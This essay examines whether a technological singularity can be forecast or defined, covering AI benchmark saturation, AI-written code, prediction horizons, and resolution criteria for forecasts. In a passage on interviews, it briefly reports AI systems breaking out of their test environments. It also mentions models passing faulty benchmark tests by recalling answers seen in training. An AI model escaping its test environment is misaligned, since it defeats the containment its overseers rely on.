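His standard also makes the argument falsifiable, because there would be a finish if people ran out of such tasks. They seem to be running out faster. AI systems took about five years to pass 50 per cent on the first set, nine months on the second and less than six months on the third. The makers chose how hard to make each set, so these times don't measure the new-work ratio, but the rounds don't seem to be of constant length.

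The third set isn't finished by the measure that ARC Prize treats as comparable between companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the 62.7 per cent in the table for the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent for a setup that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working memory. The share of the work that remains is therefore either 37 per cent or almost none, depending on whether the memory software counts as part of the system. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

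AI did finish FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI added to an easier set of mathematics problems in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected version. It then solved the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Mathematicians still have plenty of unsolved problems, but solving those is a different and more ambitious goal, because whoever wrote each Tier 4 problem already knew the answer.

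Some of the work that seemed to remain was only errors in the benchmarks. Epoch's 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42 per cent of its problems, and getting better at mathematics would not make a model agree with a wrong answer. SWE-bench also had faulty problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 of them and threw out 68 per cent, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of these that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent still had tests that reject correct solutions.

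At least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, were faulty. The best published score at the time was about 81 per cent, and scores had been rising slowly, so models seemed to be approaching a limit they would never reach. Faulty problems may have accounted for most of the missing 19 per cent. A model could still score above 84 per cent by guessing what a faulty test required or remembering the answer, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

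These scores can't show whether step 3 is true. Solving a problem on a fixed list doesn't add another to it, so the new-work ratio within a benchmark is always zero. To find out whether finished work creates more work, researchers have to look at places where people use the results.

### Code that creates more work

Software is the best place to look, because AI now writes much of it and most steps leave a record. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. Development sped up greatly at first, but the gain soon faded. Code complexity and warnings about possible faults rose and stayed up, and both were associated with slower development later.

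This comes close to showing a new-work ratio above zero, since the faster the projects added code, the more there was to check and untangle. It doesn't show a ratio of 1 or more, because the projects still ended up with more code than they would otherwise have had. The tools also dated from early 2025, and they made more mistakes than current ones and were worse at fixing them.

Newer data show a gap later in the process, between coding and release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Where activity rose by 180 per cent, each release took a little over twice as much activity as before.

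Some of the extra activity may be new work in the relevant sense, such as reviewing code, fixing its faults and integrating it with other code. But programmers may also be trying ideas they would once have considered too much trouble, and dropping most of them, or each release may contain more. The downloads suggest another limit, which more review would not remove, because users have only so much time for new software. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what happened to the code that was never released.

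Companies that expected AI to replace staff have also found work left over. Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers are hiring again, which executives attribute partly to the cost and limitations of AI. He calls this the "Klarna Effect", in which a firm boasts of cutting jobs with AI and later quietly hires people back. The report says employers had also held off hiring because of economic uncertainty, so the renewed hiring does not by itself show that AI created new tasks. It does suggest that some managers had overlooked less visible parts of the jobs they expected AI to do.

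### If machines do the new work too

Even if the argument is entirely correct and the list never gets shorter, it doesn't follow that people will be the ones working through it. A machine could do each new task as it comes up without ever finishing, just as a city's fire brigade does its job even though there will always be more fires. The four steps rule out a day when all the work is finished, but machines could still come to do all of it.

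An intelligence explosion requires only that Good's machine design better machines than people can and deal with the problems that turn up along the way. A new design may reveal a thousand more problems, but these threaten the explosion only if they slow the machine down more than its improvements speed it up.

A shift to much faster economic growth may even require endless work. Patel told Karpathy that he expects true AGI to raise growth from about 2 per cent a year to perhaps 20, because it would be "labor itself". Billions of additional minds could start companies and invent things. He compared this with Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which combined plentiful workers with borrowed technology and grew by over 10 per cent a year for decades. Growth of this kind would depend on those minds finding ever more work, and would stop if they ran out of useful things to do.

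Work that nobody could have foreseen is also consistent with a prediction horizon. Infinite growth at a finite date is the only version of the singularity that gains no support, because its main difficulty is physical. Machines that do every task would still need energy and materials.

Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, and took over much of the work people used to do by hand, while economic growth stayed on the same curve. He expects AI to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually, with growth remaining at about 2 per cent. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent without any single magical invention, and that this could happen again. Karpathy said he was suspicious of the records from before that time but had no strong opinion.

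They disagree about who will do the new tasks. When electronic computers replaced the clerks who did calculations, they created a need for programmers. For decades those programmers were people, so the number of available workers still limited the economy. Patel is imagining machines that do the new work as well.

Human labor remains a limit unless machines can do all of the work. Suppose that every 100 days of work by machines reveals 5 days of work that only people can do. A hundred people can then keep up with machines that do the work of two thousand. Beyond that, unfinished human tasks pile up, and adding machines makes the pile grow faster. If engineers halve the 5 days to 2.5, the machines can do twice as much before this happens. The limit could rise a long way before it disappears. If every ten thousand days of machine work revealed only one day of human work, a hundred people could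 keep up with a million machine workers.

If the human share of the work in software falls, releases should eventually catch up with coding activity. That would mean either that machines could review and test the code or that companies had stopped requiring it. It should be possible to tell which from the number of faults that users report.

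## Whether one can forecast the point where forecasting fails

Managers who keep finding unforeseen work can still estimate how much more to expect, but they couldn't do so past a prediction horizon, the date beyond which forecasts made now are no better than guesses. Many people think the singularity is such a date, and some object that if it were, nobody could predict it.

The objection starts from a strict definition. In Instapundit's *The AI singularity … then what?*, a blogger commenting on a newspaper column remarks that an event doesn't count as a singularity if people are able to know what lies beyond it. The charge of incoherence then has three steps:

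1. To forecast an event, people must know what will follow it.
2. By definition, they can't know what will follow a singularity.
3. So they can't forecast a singularity.

Step 1 is too strong. A forecast that other forecasts will fail has to specify when they will fail and how badly, but not what will happen instead.

Weather forecasters can predict how far ahead their forecasts will stop being useful. A forecast made today for a particular day three weeks from now would be hardly better than the historical average for that date, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow from day to day. If the error starts at 1 per cent of the largest error a forecast can have and doubles every two days, it reaches that maximum after about 13 days. Forecasters can work out this limit without knowing whether it will rain on the day in question, and they can check it against their old forecasts.

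Forecasters also know something about the period beyond their forecast horizon. A given day in Stockholm next July will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January, though nobody can forecast its exact temperature. Astronomers can give the dates of solar eclipses in the 2090s, whatever machines are doing by then, provided nothing changes the Moon's orbit.

Vinge accepted a limit of this milder kind when critics pressed him. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from thirteen people, who most often criticised the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured that claim, but he defended only a weaker one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had wanted to convey, among other things, a prediction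 horizon, by which he meant a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word.

The charge of incoherence holds against people who literally mean that nothing can be known about what follows the singularity. They can't consistently claim that it will be wonderful or fatal, and they have no reason to prepare for it in one way rather than another. Vinge's own essay begins by predicting that the human era will end.

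The computer scientist Hal Finney (1998) gave a better comparison in the same discussion. He wrote that people might be like ants to the new minds, yet ants successfully predict some of what humans do. The distant future could even be easier to foresee than what comes just after the horizon, much as the final temperature of hot coffee is easier to predict than the swirls in the cup. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict".

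### A horizon in space and a horizon at sea

A black hole's mass determines the size of its event horizon. For a hole as massive as the Sun, the radius is about three kilometres. Silver (2026) explains in *A Place at the End of Time* that a distant observer sees a falling object freeze at the horizon, while the object itself crosses in a finite time and nothing unusual happens to it there.

The horizon at sea moves with the observer. For a sailor whose eyes are 5 metres above the water, it is about 8 kilometres away, and it is still that far away after the sailor has sailed 8 kilometres towards it. Climbing to 20 metres doubles the distance. Ships can reach ports that were once beyond the horizon, although they never reach the horizon itself.

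The horizon of weather forecasting moves forward with time. It is about two weeks away today and will be about two weeks away next month. Better instruments and computers extend it a little. Forecasters always approach this horizon and never reach it, but that does not mean the events beyond it will never happen.

Vinge's argument supports the first kind. He expects the arrival of minds greater than human to make forecasts fail, so the horizon should stay at the date of their arrival as people approach it. *Telling the Future* suggests that he may not have intended a strict analogy with black holes, and his 1998 replies confirm this, but the argument for a fixed date doesn't depend on that analogy.

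Vinge's evidence that people could already feel the horizon is weaker. He reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set the things they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead, but by 1993 their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable "soon". The wall's date had moved because the writers had changed their minds about it.

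One of his routes to the singularity would also move the horizon further away. If people enhance their own minds along with their machines, they may come to understand things that would have baffled them before, and the horizon would stay fixed only for people who did not enhance their minds.

People can't tell by looking ahead whether they face a horizon they can cross or one that keeps receding. The blog post *The event horizon is near* points out that even a black hole's horizon always appears further down to someone falling in.

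Comparing growth laws makes the difference clearer. Suppose forecasters can foresee the next five doublings of machine capability, however long those take, and that a doubling currently takes two years. The table gives the last year they can foresee in three cases. In the first, every doubling takes two years. In the second, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so capability becomes infinite in 2046. In the third, every doubling still takes two years, but an event in 2046 changes the world so much that nobody can foresee what comes after it.

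| Forecast made in | Steady doubling | Shrinking doubling times | Steady doubling with a wall in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2036 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2036 | 2046 | 2040 | 2046 |
| 2041 | 2051 | 2043 | 2046 |
| 2045 | 2055 | 2045 | 2046 |

With steady growth, the forecasting horizon stays the same number of years ahead, as the horizon at sea stays the same distance from a ship. With shrinking doubling times, the horizon still moves forward, but ever more slowly, and it never passes 2046. Under a double exponential, forecasters would also see fewer and fewer years ahead, but their horizon would eventually pass any date. A wall makes no difference until it comes within the forecasters' normal range, so in 2026 they see exactly ten years ahead whether or not there is a wall.

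This assumes that forecasting across five doublings is always equally hard. If forecasters learn from experience, they may manage six or seven, and the horizon would move out in every column except where the wall blocks it. Whether Vinge's wall is opaque depends on how suddenly superhuman minds arrive. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. In a slow transition, people could study weakly superhuman systems for years and use what they learned to forecast the next ones.

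### Popper's argument and Taleb's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to distrust such forecasts. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can predict its course. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have shown that such prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument is short:

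1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise after the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Mises Wire identifies the second as the key step. Popper's reason is that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, a mathematician who could predict every line of next year's proof would already have the proof.

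This is convincing about the content of a discovery. But "how knowledge will grow" also covers whether someone will solve a problem, roughly when, and what people will then be able to do. Someone playing a strong chess program can predict with great confidence that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. For decades, chip engineers forecast how many transistors would fit on a chip without knowing all the manufacturing methods this would require.

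The conclusion is also broader than the premises allow. If knowledge strongly influences history but doesn't determine all of it, some of history may still be predictable. Popper accepted this, writing that economic theories can still be tested by their predictions and that his argument rules out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. This exception does little to make the singularity predictable, since new knowledge affects nearly everything about it.

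*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a similar point from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to report on the future to the tribe's chief planner. The thinker must predict the wheel or miss most of what matters, but anyone who can predict the wheel knows what one looks like, and so already knows how to build it.

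The example works because the idea of a wheel is a large part of the invention. People could describe a flying machine, by contrast, centuries before anybody could build one that carried a person under its own power. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is a description of this kind, because it specifies what the machine can do but does not help an engineer build it.

Popper's argument is compatible with a forecast that a capability will exist, even if nobody yet knows how it will work. It does rule out listing everything people will do with the capability, and Taleb's thinker would still miss inventions that nobody had imagined. The argument also doesn't support Good, whose forecast for the twentieth century was wrong. A forecast that leaves out the mechanism needs other evidence, such as a trend or a record of people solving similar problems, and it gives others fewer intermediate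 steps to check.

Popper's reasoning applied as well in 1800 as it does now, so it can't single out a date at which prediction fails. It supports a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. That limit has always existed and moves forward with the forecaster, though it would be fewer years away if discoveries came faster.

### Hattiangadi and Häggström

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently used reasoning like Popper's against forecasts of superhuman AI, in a video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who also does research there, transcribed her argument in his reply of November 2026. It goes roughly like this:

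1. Scenarios in which AI takes over assume that AI will become smarter than people.
2. This is supposed to happen through recursive self-improvement.
3. Nobody can specify exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people. Anyone who could would have done it already.
4. So it is purely speculative that machines will soon do this.
5. So there is no rational basis for concern.

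Häggström likes Taleb's passage but thinks that Taleb was only calling for humility, whereas Hattiangadi dismisses the whole concern. He objects that nothing in step 3 of her argument is specific to AI, so the same reasoning would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists, for instance, would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, because they expect most of it to come from new and improved technology.

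Häggström's other example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him about nuclear weapons, which nobody had yet built. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the letter had no rational basis.

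The letter is the weaker half of this example. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, so by the time of the letter physicists knew which reaction a bomb would use. Hattiangadi could answer that they had a mechanism and AI forecasters don't. The years before 1938 are harder for her to answer, because Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain one. He was right to take the possibility seriously, even though he could not have specified how to build a bomb. But people have also worried about inventions that never came, so one success doesn't show that such worries are usually justified.

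Step 3 is also flawed because it assumes that builders must be able to specify the operations of what they build. AI companies train a neural network on examples and then often can't explain how it does what it does. Someone could also know how to build a smarter machine without having built one, because the first attempt might need more chips than anyone has.

The step from 4 to 5 is also doubtful. Häggström finds the conclusion ambiguous, because Hattiangadi could mean either that superhuman AI by 2030 is very unlikely or that people should ignore it however likely it is. If she means the first, ignorance of the mechanism isn't enough, because someone who doesn't know how an event would come about usually can't justify giving it a tiny probability. If she means the second, Häggström replies that trial and error has served people well because others could learn from a plane crash, but a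 superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

A narrower version of her argument would be better. Forecasts of economic growth extend a long record of similar growth, but nobody has a record of machines that outdo people at everything. A confident date such as 2030 therefore stretches trends beyond the range where anyone has tested them. This is a fair criticism of the strength of the evidence, but it can't replace examining that evidence. Häggström similarly recommends engaging with the technical research on self-improvement.

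### Whether anyone inside would notice

If the horizon is at a fixed date, people will cross it, and some writers think they won't notice. In The Technium, Kelly imagines a caveman 100,000 years ago excitedly telling the others around a fire that they are talking to each other in words. Kelly says this could never have happened, because such a transition is visible only afterwards, from the new level. He expects life to seem ordinary during the next transition too. When he mentioned this to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up, since a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible.

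Language probably developed over so many generations that nobody lived through the whole change. This explains why early humans didn't remark on it, and it makes language a poor guide to a transition that takes a few years. People noticed railways and the atomic bomb at the time, and some dreamers realise that they are dreaming. Kelly, writing before the change he expects, is confident that "the coming phase shift to another level is real", so he must think that people at the old level can know something about it.

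A traveller falling into a black hole feels nothing at the horizon, but could calculate when they would cross it if they knew the hole's mass and their distance from its centre. Bostrom's comparison with such a fall, which he made to Business Insider in July 2026, therefore supports Kelly less than it seems to. Bostrom himself didn't treat the question about AI as undecidable. According to The Week, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, on the grounds that current systems can't keep learning, and he compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

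The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He gave the same reason as Kelly, that an exponential curve looks steep ahead from any point on it. That is a good reason to distrust a feeling that the present is special. But if every point on the curve looks alike, a historian in 2100 would find no special date on it either, and would need some other sign to identify the singularity.

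Others interviewed for the same article looked for such signs. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft thought that AI systems breaking out of their test environments showed poor network security, not a turning point. He agreed that the day when AI's improvements come mainly from AI itself was "slowly arriving", but pointed out that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. The article also discusses tests such as ARC-AGI-3, on which the best score was 30.2 per cent in late July and 62.7 per cent six weeks later. Such tests can show when machines pass a threshold, but they don't measure how far ahead anyone can forecast.

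Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, says in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) that "singularity" often refers to AI improving itself so fast that progress becomes difficult to "predict, understand or control". This definition has three conditions, and some could hold without the others. A company might automate all its research, for example, and still progress at a predictable rate. According to Fortune (2026), even enthusiasts disagree about what crossing into the singularity would be like, with Kurzweil describing an unmistakable break and Altman describing daily life that at first seems normal.

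Vinge thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, but that symptoms would appear beforehand. In his 1998 replies, he contrasted the singularity with a future in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, so that a computer a thousand times better is of little extra use. He would bet on that future if programmers went on designing every system step by step, but thought the singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods for their most powerful machines. He guessed that this would be clear in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out, fit his description well, and their breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, fourteen years after his replies.

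Another of his symptoms was true, persistent technological unemployment, which has not yet appeared. In the 2026 survey of executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms. A third symptom was that the best research groups would no longer be short of skilled people, and the figures from Anthropic may be an early sign of that. But all these are symptoms of approaching superhuman intelligence, and forecasting could fail before that intelligence arrives or still work afterward.

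### Measuring how far ahead people can see

In *Re: The Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson replied to a mailing list member who doubted that anyone could "sensibly speculate" about superintelligence. He wanted something more measurable, so he asked what counted as sensible speculation and whether the claim was about how well his own forecasts for 2098 would do on average.

Forecasters can answer such questions by scoring their predictions. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date, a forecaster gives a probability. The error is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who says 70 per cent has an error of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Someone who always says 50 per cent has an error of 0.25 on every question.

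Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from political experts for two decades, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Suppose another group's average error is 0.10 on questions one year ahead, 0.18 at three years and 0.25 at six, so that its prediction horizon for this kind of question is about six years. If the group repeats the measurement every year and keeps getting six years, the horizon moves forward as time passes, but if the result falls by a year each time, the horizon stays at a fixed date.

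The questions have to stay comparable, since a group could lengthen its horizon by asking easy ones, such as whether the Sun will rise. Forecasts also need a suitable baseline. Weather forecasters use the historical average, which works because the climate changes slowly. Technology has no such average, and the obvious substitute is to extend the current trend. But if progress is steady, experts may do no better than the trend while both are nearly always right. A score of zero against the trend would then mean that the future was easy to predict, not that it was unknowable. A test therefore has to measure the size of the errors as well as whether experts beat the trend.

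One surprise, such as the speed-up that the AI Futures Project's model did not predict in 2026, is not enough to measure a horizon. If such surprises became common in three-month forecasts and then in one-month forecasts, the horizon would be getting shorter. So far, a fault in one model could equally explain the missed speed-up.

Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed, which also limits how early a warning can come. With shrinking doubling times, as in the example, forecasts made in 2026 for 2036 would turn out to be poor, and people would still have ten years' warning before capability became infinite. With a sudden wall in 2046, the first ten-year forecasts to fail would be those made in 2037 for 2047. Forecasters would have a perfect record until the wall arrived, so any earlier warning would have to come from an argument like Vinge's about what was coming.

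## Whether a singularity can be defined precisely enough to predict

People can score a forecast once they agree on whether the event happened, but they may not agree on whether the singularity has happened. In July 2026, Sam Altman said it had, while Gary Marcus, looking at much the same AI systems, called the idea laughable.

### What resolution criteria need

People who run forecasting contests try to prevent such disputes by writing *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. They write them before anyone makes a forecast. Criteria for a singularity would need five things:

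- an observable quantity, which people can count or measure
- a threshold that the quantity must cross
- a deadline
- a judge, who decides in doubtful cases
- agreement that meeting these conditions is what people meant by the word

A prediction about the singularity can be checked if it specifies a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a judge. But the result won't settle whether the singularity has happened unless people agree that passing the threshold would count as the singularity. For example, anyone can count the AI models that companies release in a year, but hardly anyone would accept a thousand releases as the singularity.

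In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet that has nearly everything on the list. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, devised by Alan Turing, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. The loser's money goes to a charity. Three judges each spend two hours with the machine and two hours with each of three people. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four for how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat those of two of the people.

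These rules are much stricter than usual. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. Even strict rules don't set a completely fixed threshold, because the judges of 2029 will have spent years talking to chatbots and know what to look for. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and that what it takes to convince people keeps changing.

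Kurzweil's bet on human-level AI includes no agreement on what would count as a singularity. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so he could win the bet and still be wrong about the singularity.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage replaces the single test with ten tasks, of which AI systems must manage eight by the end of 2027. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. A law librarian could quickly check whether the cited cases exist. Nobel committees, however, often wait decades to reward a discovery, so someone else would have to guess whether they would reward this one. A list of tasks covers more of what people mean by intelligence than a conversation does, but each vague task needs its own judge.

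### An infinite value and a machine that surpasses everyone

A finite-time singularity seems to be the most precise definition, because a formula specifies which quantity becomes infinite and when. However, no one can measure an infinite value, so people can refute such a forecast, as they did von Foerster's, but never confirm it.

Quantities that extrapolate to infinity but mean very little are also easy to find. Shivam quotes figures from *Forbes* on the gaps between Anthropic's leading models, which were 444 days, then 186, then 73. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. Instead, the gap settled at about 60 days in 2026. A company can also shorten the gaps by giving smaller improvements a new version number.

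Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He set a deadline of the end of the twentieth century, but he didn't list the activities or say how to measure "far". His forecast still clearly failed, because no machine in 2000 came close to meeting this definition. A vague definition causes trouble only in borderline cases, and here the trouble would come mostly from "all", because anyone could deny that a machine qualifies by naming one activity at which some person is still better. Marcus lists ten such activities and remarks that one could easily think of many more.

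Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the whole comparison. In a passage that The Week quotes, they say that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to claims like "AI is now 80 per cent as intelligent as a person". It doesn't affect Good's definition, which needs no overall score because it compares the machine with people one activity at a time and requires it to surpass them at every one.

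### A billion times human intelligence

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave 2045 a number as well as a description. The machine intelligence that people create in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He got there in four steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second.
2. Ten billion people, roughly, therefore perform 10^26.
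3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
4. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, it will buy a billion times as much, or 10^35.

In this form the forecast has a quantity, a threshold and a deadline, and engineers could measure whether it came true. But the factor of a billion depends on the brain estimate in step 1, which is the top of Kurzweil's own range. If the estimate were 10^14 calculations per second instead, the same computers would be a hundred billion times more powerful than humanity. The engineers would also be measuring only computing power, so 10^35 calculations per second would meet the threshold whatever the computers were used for.

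He has also stated the forecast as a billionfold increase in human intelligence as people merge with machines, and in a 2024 interview with the *Guardian* as a millionfold increase. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, a modest delay of about six years if computing power doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips has lately done. The larger problem is that the increase can't be measured without the calculations per second, because no test of human intelligence has a unit in which one mind could score a million times as much as another.

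### World output growing by 30 per cent a year

Economists often set the threshold for explosive growth at a 30 per cent annual increase in world output, as Tom Davidson did in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At that rate the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at present. World output has never grown by much more than 7 per cent in a year since statisticians began recording it, so an ordinary boom could not meet the threshold.

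Measured economic growth is the best candidate measure of a change in growth regime. Statistical offices in many countries already publish the figures, and no AI company controls them. But the figures are biased because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal advice by 99 per cent and people use ten times as much of it. Spending on legal advice falls by 90 per cent, so any further improvement in it adds little to measured growth. Daily life could therefore change a great deal while measured growth stayed low.

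It would also signal an intelligence explosion late, because even an AI system better than every living scientist would have to wait for people to build the factories, power stations and laboratories its designs need.

### A doubled pace of AI progress

Anthropic's policy threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. This definition comes closer to the mechanism of a singularity. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already near the threshold, so this is the only candidate definition that people might plausibly say has been met.

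The main weakness of this definition is that it depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Measuring that would require comparing the company with the same company working without AI, which nobody can observe. The company also owns the data, so an outside judge sees only what it agrees to show. Because the pace could double once and then stay at that level, anyone looking for an explosion would want to see it double again in less time than the first time.

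Shivam writes that recursive self-improvement is a threshold people can in principle check, because "either a system is doing this, or it isn't". But the evidence he reports suggests that it is a matter of degree. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. AI did nearly all of the labour, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Two judges with the same records could therefore disagree about whether to credit AI or people, so the criteria have to specify whether labour or direction counts.

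### Two questions about general AI

Instead of the singularity, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, ask about artificial general intelligence. They take opposite approaches to judging whether it has arrived.

Metaculus defines general AI by four tests. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects with 90 per cent average accuracy, solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. Different judges would mostly agree on the results. But the date depends on whichever task machines master last, so a machine that could design its own successor would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model car. Leading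 systems already do very well at exams and programming, so the median forecast of October 2032 may largely reflect when forecasters expect robots to have the necessary dexterity.

The institute describes AGI as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It asks when most of its panel will agree that such a system exists. This definition is much closer to what people mean by the term, and no single odd task decides the outcome. But the panel's standards may change before the question closes. If members come to regard each new ability as mere computation, they could reject a system they would have accepted in 2026.

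Neither question is about a singularity. A machine could meet both sets of conditions and never improve itself.

### Seconds per word

Translated, a translation firm in Rome, claims to have measured how fast the world is approaching a singularity. Its metric, "Time to Edit", is the number of seconds per word that a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine's translation. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* bases its trend on over two billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators. Translators take about one second per word to check a good human translation that needs no changes, and the company defines the singularity as the point where checking and correcting a machine's translation takes no longer than that.

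Editing took about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023), which expected 1 second in about five more years. The decline was nearly linear, but it must flatten before long. A straight line would reach zero about five years after the singularity, and translators need some time to read the text they are checking. Translated supposes that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that progress has been steady because computing power, data and algorithms have improved fast enough to keep up.

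The way the company selects its data may make the threshold one that is "always approached and never reached." It leaves out sentences that translators didn't edit, on the grounds that these provide no information about editing time. Suppose a machine translates 100 sentences of equal length and gets 90 exactly right. If translators take 1 second per word to check the correct sentences and 3 seconds per word to fix the others, they average 1.2 seconds per word, but the published figure would be 3. If the machine made no mistakes, there would be no figure to publish. Translators have to read a sentence as well as change it, so the time for edited sentences will normally stay above the time for reading alone, however good the machine becomes.

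The recent figures don't show whether the trend has continued. Extending the straight line from 2015 to 2023 would give about 1.4 seconds in early 2026. OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* still gave about 2 seconds in March, but it may have repeated the old number. Translated's *Localization Efficiency Metrics* keeps the same definition.

When the company launched its Lara 3 system in October 2026, it publicised a different measure. TuttoTech's *Translated rilascia Lara 3, l’IA che batte ChatGPT e Claude* (2026) reports a blind test, run by the company itself, on 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. At least two of three professional translators approved 82 per cent of Lara 3's work without changes, compared with 69 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 67 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 53 per cent for Google Translate. This measure is better in one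 respect, because it counts the sentences that need no editing. But TuttoTech gives no approval rate for human translators, so we can't tell from the 82 per cent how close Lara 3 is to them.

Translated's definition therefore has a quantity and a threshold, but only a rough date and a judge with a stake in the result. It mainly lacks agreement that reaching the threshold would count as a singularity. Translated argues that many AI researchers consider translation the closest thing to general intelligence. Even if they do, a perfect translator might not be able to design a computer chip, and Translated says on the same page that machines "won't ever replace humans".

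### Turning a vague sentence into a question

Something is lost whenever people make the word precise, and working through one case shows how much. Take the sentence "technical progress will soon be so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before". "Technical progress" can become world output, and "so fast" can become 30 per cent a year for two years running, so that one freak year doesn't count. "Soon" can become "before 2046". For "human affairs", one might use paid work, since roughly four in five people aged 25 to 54 in rich countries have a job. The question then reads:

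*Will world output, adjusted for inflation, grow by at least 30 per cent in each of two consecutive years before 2046, and will fewer than half of people aged 25 to 54 in OECD countries have paid work in the second of those years, according to the World Bank's and the OECD's figures at the end of 2047?*

Two strangers with opposite views could bet on this question, but it no longer mentions machines. If a war halved world output and output then grew by 30 per cent a year, the growth condition would be met after two years, when the world was still 15 per cent poorer than before the war. Requiring output to exceed its previous peak would exclude this case, but also requiring AI to be the cause would mean that somebody again had to judge whether it was.

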